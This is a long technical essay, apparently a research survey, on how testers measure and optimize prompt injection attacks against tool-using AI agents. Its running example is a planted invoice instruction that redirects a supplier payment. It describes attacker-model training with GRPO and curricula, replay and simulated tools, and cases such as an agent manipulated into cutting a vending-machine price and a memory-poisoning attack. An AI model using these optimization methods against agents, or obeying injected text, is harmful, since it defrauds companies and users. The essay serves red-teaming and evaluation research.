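Var(R₁ − R₂ with separate noise) = Var(R₁ − R₂ with shared noise) + 2 · Cov(R₁, R₂ with shared noise).

Using the same random noise for both models makes their comparison less noisy if they tend to succeed and fail together, and noisier if one tends to succeed when the other fails. It doesn't change the average difference between the models. On benchmarks of knowledge questions, mathematics and programming, sharing the noise let Corvelo Benz and colleagues reach the same conclusions with up to 75 percent fewer samples.

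In the best case, the 10 percent injection above would work every time the 6 percent one does. Their outcomes would then differ in only 4 percent of paired rollouts, and the tester would need about 190 rollouts of each instead of 720.

Long agent runs are unlikely to get close to this. Sharing the noise works perfectly for steps 1 and 2 of the invoice run, before the agent has read the injection. Once the two runs differ by even one token, the same noise acts on different probabilities. If one run writes a longer sentence, the noise for a given position also lands on a different part of the reasoning. By step 7, the two outcomes may be almost independent, and sharing the noise would then save little. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared noise helps only for answers of a single token, and they didn't test agents or injections.

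The tester also needs control over the sampler, which companies that sell access to a model may not offer. An optimizer that reuses the same random draws in every round may find an injection that works only with those draws. Making new draws each round and using them for all of that round's candidates avoids this and keeps the comparison fair.

### Freezing or replaying tool outputs

A tester can also record the tools' outputs in one run and return the same outputs in later runs. This removes the tools' randomness and avoids calling live services. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes such a system, built to help developers reproduce their agents' failures. The system records every model call, tool call, and routing decision. A developer can then replay the whole run, or replay some parts and execute the rest again.

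Chawla and Koul tested their system on six recorded failures, including one in which an injection substituted a payout account. They compared it with a method that replays everything. That method returned the recorded unsafe result whether or not the developer had fixed the faulty tool, so it couldn't distinguish fixed code from faulty code in any of the six cases. Replaying a whole run would be just as useless for comparing injections, because the model's recorded decisions would stay the same when the injected text changed. The model has to run again, with only the tools' outputs frozen.

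But once the model runs again, it may make a tool call that has no recorded output. Chronicle picks recorded outputs by the tool's name and the order of the calls, and it stops with an error if the agent calls a replayed tool more or fewer times than before. If a new injection leads the agent to look up a different supplier at step 3, Chronicle would still return the original supplier's record.

Lu and colleagues instead search the recordings for a similar call. Of the 124,765 tool calls in their evaluations, 51.5 percent got a recorded output. For another 13.8 percent, a language model wrote a new output based on similar recordings. The remaining 34.7 percent differed too much from anything recorded, and the agent got an error message. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, also has a language model write missing outputs, using up to eight similar recorded calls as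 examples.

Lu and colleagues defend the errors by arguing that a call far from any recording is probably not needed to solve the task. Their data partly support this. In failed runs, 66.8 percent of the calls differed greatly from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8 percent in successful runs. But the same argument counts against the errors when the replay is used to test attacks, because an injection is meant to make the agent do something the user's task doesn't require. The harmful calls are therefore the ones most likely to be missing from a recording of normal work, and an attack could fail in the replay only because the tester had never recorded its next step.

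Frozen outputs can also be wrong when a recording exists. Suppose the agent changes the supplier's bank details at step 4 and reads the supplier's record again at step 6 to prepare the payments. A recording from a normal run still contains the old account number, so the replayed payment would go to the real supplier and the attack would appear to have failed. Chawla and Koul warn that replay isn't faithful for tools that read hidden state such as a database. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out tools that keep any state between calls, which would exclude most tools that move money or edit files.

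Replay measures the probability of harm given one particular set of tool outputs. This can help compare two similar injections, as long as the agent stays close to the recorded run. J(x) also covers other outputs the tools might return, including those that follow from the agent's new actions. Simulated environments like AgentDojo handle new actions better because their tools compute each output afresh. However, someone has to write every tool, and the simulated systems are simpler than a real company's.

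### Using one, two or three rollouts per update

Xu and colleagues tested whether an optimizer finds better attacks when it uses several rollouts for each update. Their method inserts the attacker's target action into recorded rollouts at a position that depends on what the model happened to write. An optimizer that uses a single rollout may therefore tailor the attack text to that rollout's wording. Averaging gradients over two or three rollouts should make this less likely.

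The attacks targeted two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, on the InjecAgent, AgentHarm and WebShop benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user makes the harmful request, so those attacks are jailbreaks. WebShop is a simulated online store in which the attacker tries to get the agent to pick a particular product. The table shows the attack success rate for each number of rollouts per update.

| Benchmark and model | One rollout | Two rollouts | Three rollouts |
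| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentHarm, Llama | 56.82% | 63.07% | 75.00% |
| AgentHarm, Ministral | 99.43% | not tested | not tested |
| InjecAgent, Llama | 46.00% | 45.00% | 49.00% |
| InjecAgent, Ministral | 30.00% | 34.00% | 40.00% |
| WebShop, Llama | 5.00% | 15.00% | 26.67% |
| WebShop, Ministral | 11.67% | 16.67% | 36.67% |

The baselines were GCG, the expected-reward attack of Geisler and colleagues, and two versions of UDora, which also inserts the target action into the agent's reasoning. With three rollouts, the new method beat the best baseline by 8.34 points on WebShop for both models, but by only 2 points on InjecAgent. Both versions of UDora got worse on InjecAgent with Llama as the number of rollouts rose from one to three.

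These differences are noisy. The spacing of the WebShop scores suggests about 60 test cases, and the final evaluation used one rollout per case. On Llama, the rates of 5, 15 and 26.67 percent would then be 3, 9 and 16 successes. Chance does not easily explain the increase from 3 to 16, but it could well explain the lead over the best baseline, which is 16 successes to 11.

The gain from extra rollouts may also come from a stricter stopping check, which is a simpler explanation than better gradients. The optimizer stops as soon as every rollout in the current round succeeds. An injection that works 30 percent of the time passes this check 30 percent of the time with one rollout, but only 2.7 percent with three. With one rollout, the optimizer can therefore stop early on a lucky success, and the injection may then fail in the final evaluation. Xu and colleagues didn't test the stopping rule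 separately from the averaging, so it's unclear from their results how much each contributed.

A rollout in these experiments is also much shorter than the invoice run, because it is one sampled response to an input that already contains the attack text. The optimization target is a tool name in InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and a product code in WebShop. The experiments therefore mostly test randomness in the model's response right after it reads the attack. They provide little evidence about what happens when different tool outputs make two rollouts diverge several steps before the harm.

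## When almost every attempt fails

The calculations so far assumed that injections work in 6 or 10 percent of rollouts. When the harm comes many steps after the agent reads the injected text, the success rate may be far lower, and all of an attack optimizer's attempts may fail.

### Why a delay makes success rare

In the invoice example, the attack succeeds only if the agent makes the decision the attacker wants at each of the five steps after it opens the altered invoice, from the supplier lookup (step 3) to the payment (step 7). If the agent refuses or asks the user at any of these steps, the company keeps its money.

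Suppose an injection succeeds only if all five of the agent's decisions favor the attacker, and each does so with probability 0.8. The injection then succeeds in 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of runs. With a probability of 0.5 per decision, the success rate is about 3 percent, and with 0.2 it is about 0.03 percent, or one run in 3,125. Against the same agent, an injection that needed only one decision would succeed in 80, 50 or 20 percent of runs.

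These figures treat the five decisions as independent, which they probably aren't. Multiplying is correct if each factor is the probability that a decision goes the attacker's way given that all the earlier ones did. The error is using the same number for every decision. An agent that accepts a false premise at step 4 and changes the bank details has that change in its context, and it may have little reason to doubt the new account later. If the decision at step 4 goes the attacker's way with probability 0.2 and the other four do with probability 0.9 each, the attack succeeds in 13 percent of runs.

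Differences between runs have a similar effect. Suppose the agent is trusting in half of all runs, with a probability of 0.9 at each decision, and wary in the other half, with a probability of 0.1. A tester who measured each decision separately would find an average of 0.5 and predict a success rate of 3 percent, but the true rate would be about 30 percent.

The product can also be too high. Wording insistent enough to get the bank details changed may make the agent more suspicious at step 5, and a rule that blocks all payments to new accounts makes the last factor zero.

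There is little direct evidence on this. Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's results on AgentDyn by task length. The share of user tasks the agent completed under attack fell steadily, from 100 percent at two steps to 23.6 percent at more than ten, as one would expect if every step is another chance to fail. The attack success rate, however, peaked at around six steps. This is only weak evidence against treating attack success as a simple product of per-step probabilities, because the length of the user's task is not the distance between the injection and the harm. Shopping tasks also average 9.3 steps, compared with about 6.3 in the other two settings, so an apparent effect of length may partly be an effect of setting.

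The attacker trained in *PISmith* succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 95 percent of attempts on InjecAgent, which checks only the next action or two, but in 24 percent on AgentDojo, which checks the state after the run. This fits the idea that attacks succeed less often when more has to go right. However, adding training cases from AgentDyn raised the AgentDojo rate to 52 percent, so a large part of the gap came from the attacker's narrow training.

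### When a batch of attempts teaches nothing

Several methods for training an attacker model build on GRPO, which learns by comparing attempts at the same case. The attacker model writes K injections for one combination of user task and attacker's goal, and the tester runs the target agent once on each. Every attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The group average serves as the baseline, so the tester doesn't need a separate model to predict the probability of harm.

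If all K attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all of them succeed. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the probability of an informative group is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

The table applies this to the three invoice calculations with groups of eight.

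| Probability per decision | Success rate s | Informative groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 33% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.26% |

In the last row, the tester has to run about 390 groups on average to get a single informative one.

The formula applies to one case at a time. If some cases are easier than others, using their average success rate gives too high a figure. Suppose injections succeed 30 percent of the time on a tenth of the cases and never on the rest. The average is 3 percent, from which the formula predicts that 22 percent of groups will be informative, but the true share is about 9 percent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) therefore uses a formula of this kind only as a reference point for the observed groups.

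According to the same paper, a zero advantage doesn't stop training. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which still affects the attacker when all the rewards are equal. The attacker's weights may therefore keep changing without it learning anything about the target.

Uninformative groups seem to accompany poor results. In training without attacks, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This doesn't establish the cause, since a weaker model will also fail every attempt on more problems.

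At a success rate of 3 percent, about nine in ten informative groups of eight contain just one success. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. A single success among eight attempts therefore gets an advantage of 2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. If all eight injections were equally good and one succeeded by luck, training would still strongly reinforce that one in the attacker model.

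### Earlier answers to sparse reward

One remedy is to discard the uninformative groups. The DAPO method samples extra cases and keeps only groups with mixed results, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. This works if enough cases are neither too easy nor too hard. Against a robust target, it would discard almost the entire batch, as *PISmith* notes.

Another option is to learn from failures. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes an advantage of +1 for every success and −1 for every failure, regardless of the other results in the group. A group of eight failures then makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts, and the paper proves that on average this raises the probability of at least one success in a group. But the average update is proportional to the gradient of s, which becomes very small when successes are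 extremely rare. The attacker learns almost nothing from eight failed injections about which of the many other possible texts would work, so most of the update is noise.

RL-Hammer, the method from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), trains the attacker model against an easy target and a robust one at the same time, with a graded reward. This is meant to let the attacker discover strategies on the easy target that carry over to the robust one. In *PISmith*'s tests on InjecAgent, RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 86 percent of attempts, compared with 11 percent for ordinary GRPO.

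*PISmith* addresses two problems that appeared in its experiments with ordinary GRPO. The first is entropy collapse, in which the attacker model overfits to its few successes and starts writing nearly identical injections, so it stops discovering new ones. The second is that even when the attacker keeps exploring, it learns too little from its rare successes. *PISmith* adds a bonus for variety that grows when rewards are low, and gives extra weight to successes when they are rare.

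Its tests of the separate parts used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections. The average success rate per attempt was 5 percent with ordinary GRPO, 9 percent with the extra weight alone, 57 percent with the variety bonus alone, and 87 percent with both. The bonus therefore matters most, and the extra weight helps little until the attacker has some successes to learn from.

*PISmith* justifies the extra weight by arguing that failures otherwise dominate the update. This seems inconsistent with the advantage formula, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so a single success already counts as much as all the failures combined. The extra weight also strengthens the update from a lucky success. The extra weight clearly helped in these tests, but they covered question answering and similar tasks in which a judge model scored one response. It may help less in long agent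 runs, where more of the outcome depends on chance.

Neither change can produce the first success. Multiplying an advantage of zero by any weight still gives zero, and the variety bonus only keeps the attacker trying. The attacker has to succeed at least occasionally before it can learn from the target, unless the tester switches to a score that rewards partial progress.

### Training against a sequence of targets

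Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem and solve it with a curriculum, a sequence of targets ordered from easy to hard. They first train the attacker model against a target it can already beat some of the time, then continue training it against more robust targets until they reach the one they care about. The attacker's tasks and the training method, *PISmith*, stay the same throughout.

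Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and measure its success rate against the next target. A rate above zero means some groups will be informative. If the rate is zero, they look for an easier target to train against first. This test takes much less compute than a failed training stage.

Yin and colleagues run their main experiment on AgentDyn. The attacker starts as a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and trains only on the 180 cases in the GitHub setting. They then test it on all 560 cases, with ten injections per case. The final targets are two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra.

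| Targets during training | Tested against | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna only | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

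RL-Hammer also scored zero against both models despite having an easy target to train on, so that is evidently not enough by itself. Yin and colleagues suggest a reason, based on the injections the different attackers wrote. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini had learned to contradict the user's request openly. This works on a weak model, but developers train robust models to reject it.

The attacker needed only a little success before the last stage of training to improve during it. After training only on GPT-5-nano, the attacker failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts on the GitHub cases. After additional training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9 percent of attempts. These successes were concentrated in about 11 of the 180 cases, so the success rate within ten attempts was 6.1 percent. It would have been about 17 percent if all cases had been equally hard. The last stage still raised the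 success rate within ten attempts to 58.3 percent on the GitHub cases, and to 45.0 and 31.7 percent in the two settings the attacker had never trained on.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that zero successes in 1,800 attempts doesn't mean success was impossible. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.17 percent would be compatible with this result. An attack that needed five decisions, each with a probability of 0.2, would fail 1,800 times in a row more often than not.

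Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the stage from GPT-5-nano directly to Terra obtained a small learning signal, although they say it never obtained one. After that stage, the attacker succeeded in 1.2 percent of attempts on the GitHub cases. These successes, about 22 in total, all came from about four cases. The attacker had probably come across a few successes during training and learned to repeat them, without finding anything that worked more widely.

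The attacker that reached 45.0 percent went through three training stages and the one that reached 1.6 percent only two, so some of the difference could come from the additional training. But the choice of target matters a great deal even with the same number of stages. Both curricula that end with Luna have two stages, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-nano raised the success rate within ten attempts from 1.4 to 87.5 percent. The experiment did not measure how much the results vary between repeated training runs. This variation could be large near a cold start, where one lucky success may decide whether an attacker begins to learn.

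A trained attacker can also avoid the cold start on other models. Without further training, the Terra attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 21.8 to 95.4 percent of cases against six models it had never trained on. The untrained attacker scored zero against five of them and 0.2 percent against the sixth, Muse-Spark-1.2. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the Terra attacker's success rate on that model from 35.5 to 82.3 percent.

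### Does this apply to delayed harm?

Yin and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the target's "response" fulfills the attacker's task. They don't specify whether a response is one message or a completed run, but a completed run is much more likely, since AgentDyn's check covers the whole run.

However, the harm can come early even when the reward comes at the end of the run. The attackers' tasks in AgentDyn are simple, and every attacker in the successful curriculum learned to ask for the harmful action before the user's own task. In the invoice example, the equivalent would be getting the agent to send the money at step 3. Success was therefore probably rare because robust models seldom take the first deviating action, not because many later decisions also had to favor the attacker. The results are good evidence about how to train attackers against robust targets, but not about long delays.

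The cold-start problem is the same whatever makes success rare, since the probability of an informative group depends only on s and K. But a curriculum of targets may work less well when the harm is delayed. Suppose the next target lowers the probability of success at each decision from 0.5 to 0.3. If the harm takes one decision, 94 percent of groups of eight are still informative, but if it takes five independent decisions, the share falls from 22 percent to about 2 percent. The tester would then need more intermediate targets, with smaller differences between them. This problem would be smaller if the later decisions mostly follow from the first, as they may when the agent has accepted a false premise.

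Each additional target also requires another round of training. Yin and colleagues stopped before GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, because they couldn't afford to train against it. The attacker trained against Terra already succeeded against Sol in 2.9 percent of attempts, a higher rate than it had needed to start learning against Terra.

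## The cost of running whole trajectories

Cost stopped Yin and colleagues from training against the most robust model in its family, and it limits any optimizer that scores injections by running the agent from start to finish. If the optimizer tries N candidates and runs the agent m times on each, the total cost is roughly

N · m · (restoring the environment + all model calls in one run + all tool calls in one run).

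An invoice run has eight model calls and seven tool calls, because the last step is only a message to the user. Each model call processes more tokens than the one before, because the agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. If the first call processes 4,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the eight calls process 60,000 tokens in total. A run of sixteen steps would process 184,000, about three times as many. A server that keeps its intermediate results between calls processes only the new tokens, which cuts the eight-step total to 11,000.

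Tools add waiting time, and after each run the tester has to undo whatever the agent did. For agents that operate a desktop computer and a browser, *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses a virtual machine that testers can reset from a snapshot. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes more than 50 environments that testers can run in many copies at once and reset to any chosen state. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

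### From 204,800 evaluations to 16.4 million model calls

Hofer and colleagues ran GCG for 800 rounds with 256 candidates in each, or 204,800 evaluations per optimization. Each evaluation takes one model pass to compute the probability of a fixed target string. Evaluating each candidate with ten eight-step rollouts instead would take 80 model calls per candidate, or about 16.4 million per optimization.

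The difference in running time is even larger than the difference in the number of calls, because a model can process all the tokens of a fixed string at once, but an agent has to write its reasoning and tool calls one token at a time. The fixed-string optimization took 1.5 hours on average, so 80 times as many calls would take five days even if each agent call were as fast as a scoring pass. If each tool call took one second, tool calls would add 166 days, and ten seconds for each reset would add another 237 days. The tester could shorten these delays by running many copies in parallel.

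The table shows how far several shortcuts would reduce the number of model calls in this example.

| How the optimizer scores candidates | Model calls |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed string, one pass each | 204,800 |
| Ten full rollouts each | 16.4 million |
| Ten rollouts each, restarted where the agent has just read the injection | 12.3 million |
| Ten rollouts each, stopped after step 4 if the bank details are unchanged | 9.0 million |
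| Fixed string for all, then ten full rollouts for the best five per round | 524,800 |

The fourth row uses the earlier assumption that the agent changes the bank details in 10 percent of runs.

### Restarting where the agent reads the injection

Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on the injection, so a tester can record them once, save the state of the environment, and start every rollout at step 3 with a different injection in the invoice.

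Restarting overstates J(x) because it leaves out the chance that the agent never opens the altered invoice. If the agent opens it in 60 percent of runs, a success rate of 8 percent after the restart corresponds to 4.8 percent overall. The ranking of injections stays the same as long as their wording doesn't affect whether the agent opens the invoice. Comparisons are also less noisy because all candidates share the same beginning. But an optimizer may find an injection that works only after that beginning. Recording several beginnings reduces this risk.

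Liao and colleagues restart for a different reason. In early tests, GPT-4o often failed to reach the page with the injection, so those runs didn't show what it would have done there. They added a setting in which prepared actions take the agent directly to that page, alongside end-to-end runs in which it has to find its own way. The restarted runs measure how vulnerable an agent is once it has read the injection, while the end-to-end runs also measure whether it gets that far.

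Restarting saves only a quarter of the model calls in the invoice example. It would save far more if the agent read the injection at step 40 of 50. The steps between the injection and the harm still have to run, so restarting doesn't reduce the number of model calls the delay adds.

### Stopping runs early

A tester can end a run once its result is certain, for example when the money has left the account at step 7. This loses no information about the attack, but it saves only the computation needed to generate the final message.

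To save more model calls, the tester has to guess how undecided runs will end. If the tester stops every run in which the bank details are unchanged after step 4, the average run takes 4.4 model calls instead of 8, but the tester misses any run in which the agent would have changed them at step 6. An optimizer that uses these scores will also favor injections that act early, because those that act late never receive credit.

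The tester could also stop a run as soon as the agent starts on the attacker's task and count it as a success, but this can overstate the danger. Liao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an agent attempted the attacker's task, and program checks to record whether it succeeded. Every agent they tested had a higher attempt rate than success rate. The highest attempt rate was 92.5 percent, while the highest success rate in the restarted runs was 66.2 percent. The researchers attribute the failures to the agents' limited ability, so the gap may shrink as agents improve.

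### Screening candidates with a cheap score

The method in the last row of the table combines two scores. The optimizer ranks all 256 candidates in a round by the probability of a fixed string, then runs the agent only on the best five. This removes about 97 percent of the model calls, but the agent never runs on a good injection that ranks below the top five.

For screening, false alarms are less harmful than misses because they only waste some rollouts. The judge that Hofer and colleagues used to score an agent's first response didn't reject any attack that the full check later confirmed. However, only about half of the attacks it approved on Qwen3-4B, and 29.4 percent of those on GPT-5, had succeeded. Together with the judge's overall accuracy, these figures imply that it approved about 98 percent of the attacks on Qwen3-4B and 20 percent of those on GPT-5. Using it as a screen would therefore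 have avoided almost no full rollouts on Qwen3-4B, the weak model, but about four in five on the more robust GPT-5.

The lack of misses is less reassuring for delayed harm. The same judge had guided the search that produced these attacks, so an injection that left no trace in the first response, like the one in the invoice example, would probably have been discarded before the comparison.

### Practicing on a smaller agent

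Compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so a tester can save a lot of computing by optimizing an injection against a small model and then using it on a larger one. Hofer and colleagues tested this with GCG injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. On the same 20 task pairs, the single-task injections succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs on Qwen3-4B and 24.7 percent on the larger Qwen3-32B. The rate was below 2 percent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

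These numbers are for token-level attacks from a single source model, and attacks in ordinary language may transfer better. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained, for instance, succeeded against several models it had never trained on.

A small agent is also a poor substitute when the harm takes many steps, because it may follow the injection but fail to complete the later steps. In the invoice example, it might change the bank details at step 4 but make a mistake when preparing the payments. The optimizer would then discard an injection that would have caused the loss with a more capable agent.

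### Simulated tools

A tester can have a language model write the tool outputs instead of connecting the agent to real software. This avoids building each tool and risks no real money. It may not save computation, because each tool call now needs its own model call. In the invoice example, this would nearly double the number of model calls.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models predict the result of a tool call. Each model received the current state of an environment, the call and the tool's program code, and had to predict the tool's output and every change to the stored data. The benchmark compared these predictions with the result of running the code. When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the stored data correctly in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Accuracy fell sharply when data had to change, as the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show.

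| Changes to stored data | Correct output | Correct stored data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

In at least 68 percent of cases with three to six changes, the simulated tool must have returned exactly the right output but gotten the stored data wrong. The agent would see nothing unusual, and the error would appear only when a later step depended on the data. Liu and colleagues require an exact match, so some of these errors may be harmless. Their main tests also ran the models without extended reasoning. But the models received the correct state before every call, whereas in a long simulated run they might have to work from their own earlier mistakes.

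Suppose the company's real payment system accepts new bank details only after a second employee approves them. A simulator that lacks this rule confirms the change at step 4, and the simulated money goes to the attacker at step 7. The optimizer records a success and searches for similar injections, although none of them would work at the company.

*Gecko* (2026) gives an idea of how often a tool simulator might accept an invalid call. It was built to help agents correct their own tool calls, and it checks each call before producing an output. With three different language models doing the checking, it caught every syntactic error but only 63 to 71 percent of semantic errors. A semantic error could be a correctly formatted account number that belongs to nobody.

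Such errors do more damage when injections are optimized than when they are chosen at random. Suppose one candidate in a hundred exploits a flaw in the simulator and succeeds in half of all simulated runs, while the best real attack succeeds in 10 percent. An optimizer that tries enough candidates will choose the one that exploits the flaw. More simulated runs can expose an injection that scored well by luck, but here they would only reproduce the false success rate. The tester has to run the finished injection on the real system or a faithful copy.

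Errors can also hide a real attack, just as frozen tool outputs can, if the simulator forgets the changed bank details by step 7.

### OpenAI's simulator for the Atlas browser agent

In its December 2025 post on Atlas, OpenAI says that harmful tasks such as sending an email or making a bank transfer take many steps, and that the signal of a successful attack is sparse and delayed. It gives this as a reason for using reinforcement learning, which it says suits such rewards. It also wants to benefit from improvements in its own models and to spend large amounts of computing on the search.

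Besides using the final reward, the attacker model can read the simulator's record of the target agent's reasoning and actions and revise its draft several times. Unlike the outcome R, that record would show that the agent had changed the bank details but stopped at step 6. The attacker can then work out which step went wrong, although every draft requires another run.

OpenAI's claim that attacks can last "tens (or even hundreds)" of steps rests on one demonstration, which is weak evidence. A user asks for an out-of-office reply, and the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI doesn't say how many steps this took. A harmful task could also take a hundred steps without a hundred-step delay, because the agent may start on it right after reading the injection. OpenAI also says that its attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared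 in human testing or outside reports, but it gives no figures.

### How GPT-Red trains an attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes in more detail OpenAI's training method, which trains an attacker model and several target agents against each other. Each round starts with a task, a target agent, a goal for the attacker and a place for the injection, usually a tool output. The attacker tests drafts on the target and submits a final version. If that version breaks the rules on what a realistic attacker could change, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the training system inserts it in the chosen place and resumes the target from there.

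The reward depends on the final run, and the system discards the earlier test runs. An attacker that tests ten drafts therefore needs eleven runs of the target to get one reward. The restart avoids repeating the steps before the injection, but the steps after it have to run each time.

Wallace and colleagues say that training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of the company's recent GPT-5 models, and they call it the largest safety training run ever documented. Both claims come from the company, and the paper includes no compute or cost figures that an outsider could check. The company then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6.

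One experiment in the paper measured the benefit of testing drafts. An attacker model without special training either made independent attempts or revised its text after each response. With the same number of queries to the target, revising succeeded more often, and the advantage grew with more queries. However, the experiment used conversations in which the attacker tried to make a model break its instructions, not long agent runs. In another experiment, attacks found against one of nine target models often failed on the other eight, so attacks developed on a stand-in agent may also fail on the real target.

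The paper plots three runs each of GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, on ten data-theft tasks. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones. The paper also says that training only the attacker, against fixed targets, produced a narrower attacker, but doesn't show those results.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including lowering the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This shows that an attack developed in a simulator can work outside it, but one machine and three goals are too few to estimate how often such attacks fail on real systems.

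### Improving the text or sampling more runs

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between improving an injection and running it more often. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues studied this choice for jailbreaks in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). They ran five existing attack methods on four open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and sampled many replies to the prompts that each attack produced as it ran. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model rated at least one reply as harmful.

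One optimization step used as much compute as sampling 35 to 392 replies, depending on the method (92 for GCG). Most attacks still used nearly all their compute on optimization and sampled only one reply at the end. Moving some of that compute to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total compute, or cut the compute needed for the same success rate by up to a factor of 100.

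Beyer and colleagues also compared later prompts with the first one in each search. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently found better prompts. The other methods' success seems to have come largely from more attempts. A success late in a search is therefore weak evidence that the search improved the prompt.

The number of replies sampled can change which model looks safer. After a GCG attack, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer in 20 percent of cases with one reply, and Llama 3.1 8B did in 37 percent. With 50 replies, the rates were 87 percent for Gemma and 79 percent for Llama.

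How well this carries over to agents depends on how much compute each sample takes. An eight-step rollout takes at least as much as eight short replies, so the compute for one GCG step with a fixed target string, which is enough for 92 replies, would cover at most about 11 rollouts. But if the optimizer ran ten rollouts for each of 256 candidates, one step would take 2,560 rollouts, and extra runs of an existing injection would take little compute by comparison.

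The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot can ask repeatedly and keep the most harmful answer, but an outsider can't make the company process the same invoice 50 times. Sending the invoice to 50 companies is closer to repeated attempts. If the injection worked independently at each with probability 0.02, the chance of at least one loss would be 64 percent.

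### Reusing what earlier attacks taught

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of runs by keeping a written record of earlier attacks. Their system, PIMiner, uses a language model to revise each injection over at most ten attempts. Another model then sorts the successes and failures into a library of strategies, and a third picks the relevant entries for each new case. The library can be used against a new target without further training.

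According to Wang and colleagues, building the library cost about $20 in queries to the target models, while methods based on reinforcement learning may need 10,000 queries, which can cost more than $100 for a target like GPT-5. PIMiner's training set allows at most 1,600 attempts, so each attempt costs at least as much and the saving comes from making fewer. The $20 excludes the attacker's own models, which ran on a subscription. At one cent per rollout, the two million rollouts for a single optimization in the GCG example would cost about $20,000.

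On AgentDojo, PIMiner succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 53 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for *PISmith*. Against GPT-4.1-nano, PIMiner succeeded in 63 percent of cases and *PISmith* in 81 percent. Neither difference is precise, because PIMiner's rates come from only 30 test cases and the *PISmith* rates come from that method's own paper.

Wang and colleagues designed PIMiner by hand. They say an automatic trial-and-error search over attacker designs would be "prohibitively expensive", because testing a design on even one case usually takes several rounds between the attacker and the target. They don't estimate the cost, but at their own price, rebuilding the library for each of 100 designs would cost about $2,000 in target queries, which a large company could easily afford. The attacker's models would add to this, as would the larger test sets needed to tell similar designs apart.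 With 30 cases, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a search would often keep the wrong design.

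## Harm that appears only after further reasoning

When the agent sends the company's money at step 7, it may no longer need the injected text. It pays the account in the supplier's record, and would do so even if the invoice had disappeared after step 4. The outcome R is the same as in a run where the agent followed the planted text at every step. But how the injection's influence reached step 7 affects how an optimizer can improve the injection and whether a defender can trace the loss back to it.

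### Four kinds of delay

- **The planted text is still in context.** The agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so a comment it passed over at step 3 can still affect step 6. A harmless example is a line asking for totals in euros, which matters only when the agent writes its report at step 8.
- **The agent's own plan carries the influence.** At step 3 the agent writes that it should update the supplier's details before paying. At step 4 it follows its own plan.
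- **Stored data carries it.** The bank details changed at step 4 stay on file and redirect next month's payment, in a run that never opens the altered invoice.
- **The harm waits for a condition.** The text asks for something only if an invoice exceeds a certain sum, and nothing happens until such an invoice arrives.

A condition determines only when the influence takes effect. The influence must still be kept somewhere until then, so a condition always occurs with one of the other three. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, treats timing and storage as separate properties. In one of its cases, a document about Albert Einstein contained an injection aimed at Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Copilot wrote the summary the user wanted and asked whether it had been helpful. The user's reply met the condition, and Copilot stored a malicious instruction in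 its memory that affected later conversations.

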